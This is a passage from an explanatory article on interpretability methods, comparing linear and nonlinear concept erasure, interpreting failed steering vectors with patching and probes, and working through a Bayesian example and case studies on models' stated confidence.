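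The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the spread of the two groups differs most. The team tested it on 80 image tasks and on sycophancy, gender and safety at the middle layer of 13 language models, for 39 combinations of model and concept. After each erasure, they trained a new nonlinear probe and measured how much more accurate it was than always guessing the more common label. They also limited how much accuracy a second probe could lose on a concept that should survive, such as profession when erasing gender.

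The table shows the new probe's average lead on the language models, in percentage points. The number in brackets is how many combinations stayed within the limit.

| Method | At most 1 point lost | At most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE, then two spread directions | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

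Each average covers only the combinations within the limit, so the third row probably gets worse under a looser limit because harder cases enter the average. Comparing the last two rows supports staying near natural activations, although the unconstrained version also used one fixed step size for all inputs.

After the two linear steps in the second row, the probe's accuracy for sycophancy was 56.3 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for guessing. A linear subspace of at most three dimensions therefore contained all the information about sycophancy that this probe could find, which is further evidence against sycophancy resisting steering because it is encoded nonlinearly. For gender and safety, the probe was still 14.8 and 11.5 points more accurate than guessing after the linear steps, and MANCE++ reduced these margins to 1.0 and 0.2 points.

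After linear erasure, a nonlinear probe might still recover gender partly by inferring it from profession, because the two are correlated in these biographies. The remaining signal therefore need not be a nonlinear code for gender. Avitan and colleagues also tested only with probes, so they don't show whether the models use that signal. An experimenter could test this by putting the activations their method returns back into the model, since they have the original size. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, doesn't guarantee activations of the original size.

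If behaviour changes after linear erasure but not after erasing random directions, the model uses a linear signal there, though that signal may only overlap with the concept. Liu found this pattern when erasing the overthinking direction. However, Liu used a plain projection instead of LEACE, and a variant that corrected for ordinary variation in the activations lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

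If nonlinear erasure changes the behaviour but linear erasure does not, the model may be using a nonlinear code, or the erasure may have damaged something else. For example, if the concept is the product of two signs, deleting both directions in which the activations spread would remove the whole plane, including the signs themselves, which the model may need. Erasing an unrelated concept with edits of the same size would help to show whether the damage is specific. If neither linear nor nonlinear erasure changes the behaviour, the model may not use the concept at that site, or it may have another copy.

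### Which claim each pattern allows

| Results | Claim they allow |
|---|---|
| The vector fails, and so does the positive control | None, since the procedure might miss a real effect |
| The average effect is zero, but the same inputs shift the same way each time | The vector affects something the model uses, perhaps not the concept |
| Changing the whole prompt doesn't change the behaviour | This contrast is irrelevant to the behaviour |
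| Changing the prompt works, patching the site doesn't, and probes fail | The concept acts elsewhere, with no sign of it at this site |
| The same, but a probe succeeds | The concept is readable at the site, with no sign that the model uses it there |
| Patching the whole state and a small linear subspace both work, with similar effects | The concept is linear at this site, and the vector was the wrong push |
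| Whole-state patching works, but small linear subspaces fail | A nonlinear code is possible, as is a poor search or the wrong labels |
| The same, and a restricted nonlinear intervention passes a new test but fails on a copy with random weights | The model probably uses a nonlinear code of the proposed kind |
| Only nonlinear erasure changes the behaviour, and control concepts survive | The model uses something that linear erasure left behind |

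### How much each result should change one's mind

An example with invented probabilities shows how to combine the results of several tests. We start by giving each of the four explanations a 25 percent chance. After each test, we multiply each explanation's current probability by the chance of that result if the explanation were true, then rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent.

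Each cell below shows the assumed chance of the result, followed by the explanation's updated probability.

| Explanation | Steering fails | Whole-state patch works | Linear-subspace patch fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.95 → 30% | 0.05 → 4% | 0.90 → 6% |
| Present but unused | 0.95 → 30% | 0.05 → 4% | 0.90 → 6% |
| No linear subspace | 0.80 → 25% | 0.90 → 57% | 0.80 → 82% |
| Missed linear subspace | 0.50 → 16% | 0.90 → 36% | 0.10 → 6% |

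The probability of the nonlinear explanation stays at 25 percent after the steering vector fails. Failure is likely if that explanation is true, but even more likely if the concept is absent or unused.

The whole-state patch is 18 times as likely to work under either of the last two explanations as under the first two, but it doesn't help to choose between the last two. The subspace patch provides nearly all the evidence for a nonlinear code over a missed linear one. It favours the nonlinear code by a factor of 8, while the steering failure favours it by a factor of 1.6.

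None of the three results can distinguish a concept the model doesn't represent from one it represents but doesn't use, because each result is assumed to be equally likely in both cases. Telling them apart would require a probe.

If whole-state patching had failed instead, with chances of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10 under the four explanations, the probability of the nonlinear explanation would have dropped to 4 percent. There would then be little reason to look for curves at that site.

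The 82 percent depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | No linear subspace | Missed linear subspace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 6% |
| The subspace search misses a real linear code 40% of the time, not 10% | 68% | 21% |
| The whole-state patch works 30% of the time without the concept, not 5% | 51% | 4% |
| Nonlinear codes start at 5%, the other three at about 32% each | 41% | 20% |
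| The first and third changes together | 26% | 50% |

The first change is realistic because multiplying the chances assumes that the tests fail independently. Bad labels can make a steering vector and a subspace search fail together, even when the code is linear. Before relabelling, this calculation would have made the Othello network look like a strong case for a nonlinear code.

Logit lens results from a small model can help set the starting probabilities. Billa found that the logit lens's accuracy on a concept in a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted how well steering worked in Llama-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. If the logit lens is accurate on a concept in a small model, a linear explanation should get a higher starting probability in the larger one. This applies only to concepts with a known next word.

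### From a first null to a claim about confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tried to change the confidence that Gemma 3 27B states in its answers by adding a vector at the colon just before the answer begins, but the confidence rating didn't change. The same method did change the rating on the same questions when they applied it at the line break after the answer, so the procedure itself worked.

They also tried to restore the rating by patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average, which lowered the rating to the bottom of the scale, and then put back one original activation at a time. The line break's activation restored part of the rating, most strongly at layer 25, but the colon's restored none.

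A linear probe explained about 20 percent of the variation in ratings at the colon and about 75 percent at the line break. The researcher can therefore claim that the colon holds a little information related to confidence, but that the model doesn't seem to use it there. This is unsurprising, since the model hasn't yet written the answer it will rate. These results don't suggest a nonlinear code.

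Later parts of the study show how copies of the same information can make a test misleading. When over a hundred tokens separated the line break from the rating, stopping the final token from attending to the line break had no effect. In a much shorter prompt, the same block changed 21 percent of the ratings, about twice as many as a control. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, replacing the activation at the line break with an average had no clear effect, although patching and swapping had shown that it carried confidence. The team attributes this to further copies in the model's written reasoning.

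It is less clear whether a fixed vector fully captures confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. Kumaran and colleagues found that patching and swapping at the line break worked about as well as in Gemma, but steering was weaker. The lowest and highest average ratings that Miao and Ungar reached on trivia questions show that they also had trouble moving this model's confidence.

| Vector built from | Tested on | Lowest | Unsteered | Highest |
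|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 29 | 66 | 93 |
| Maths | Trivia | 53 | 59 | 64 |
| Trivia | Trivia | 46 | 61 | 68 |

The first row is a positive control, because the same method and strengths had a large effect on maths problems. Miao and Ungar attribute the weak results to the model's high starting confidence, but this can't explain why the trivia ratings hardly fell. Building the vector from trivia nearly doubled the range, from 12 to 22 points, so part of the problem was that the original vector fitted the questions badly.

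In the table of patterns, this case is one where patching the whole state works but the steering vector has a weak effect, and there is no result yet for linear subspaces. A linear probe explained 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence on new questions, which favours a linear code, although the two teams used different prompts and sites.

The researcher can claim that Qwen uses information at the line break to set its rating, and that a fixed vector moves the rating only part of the way. Before calling the rest of the effect nonlinear, the researcher would first need to show that patching linear subspaces at the line break has a smaller effect than patching the whole state.
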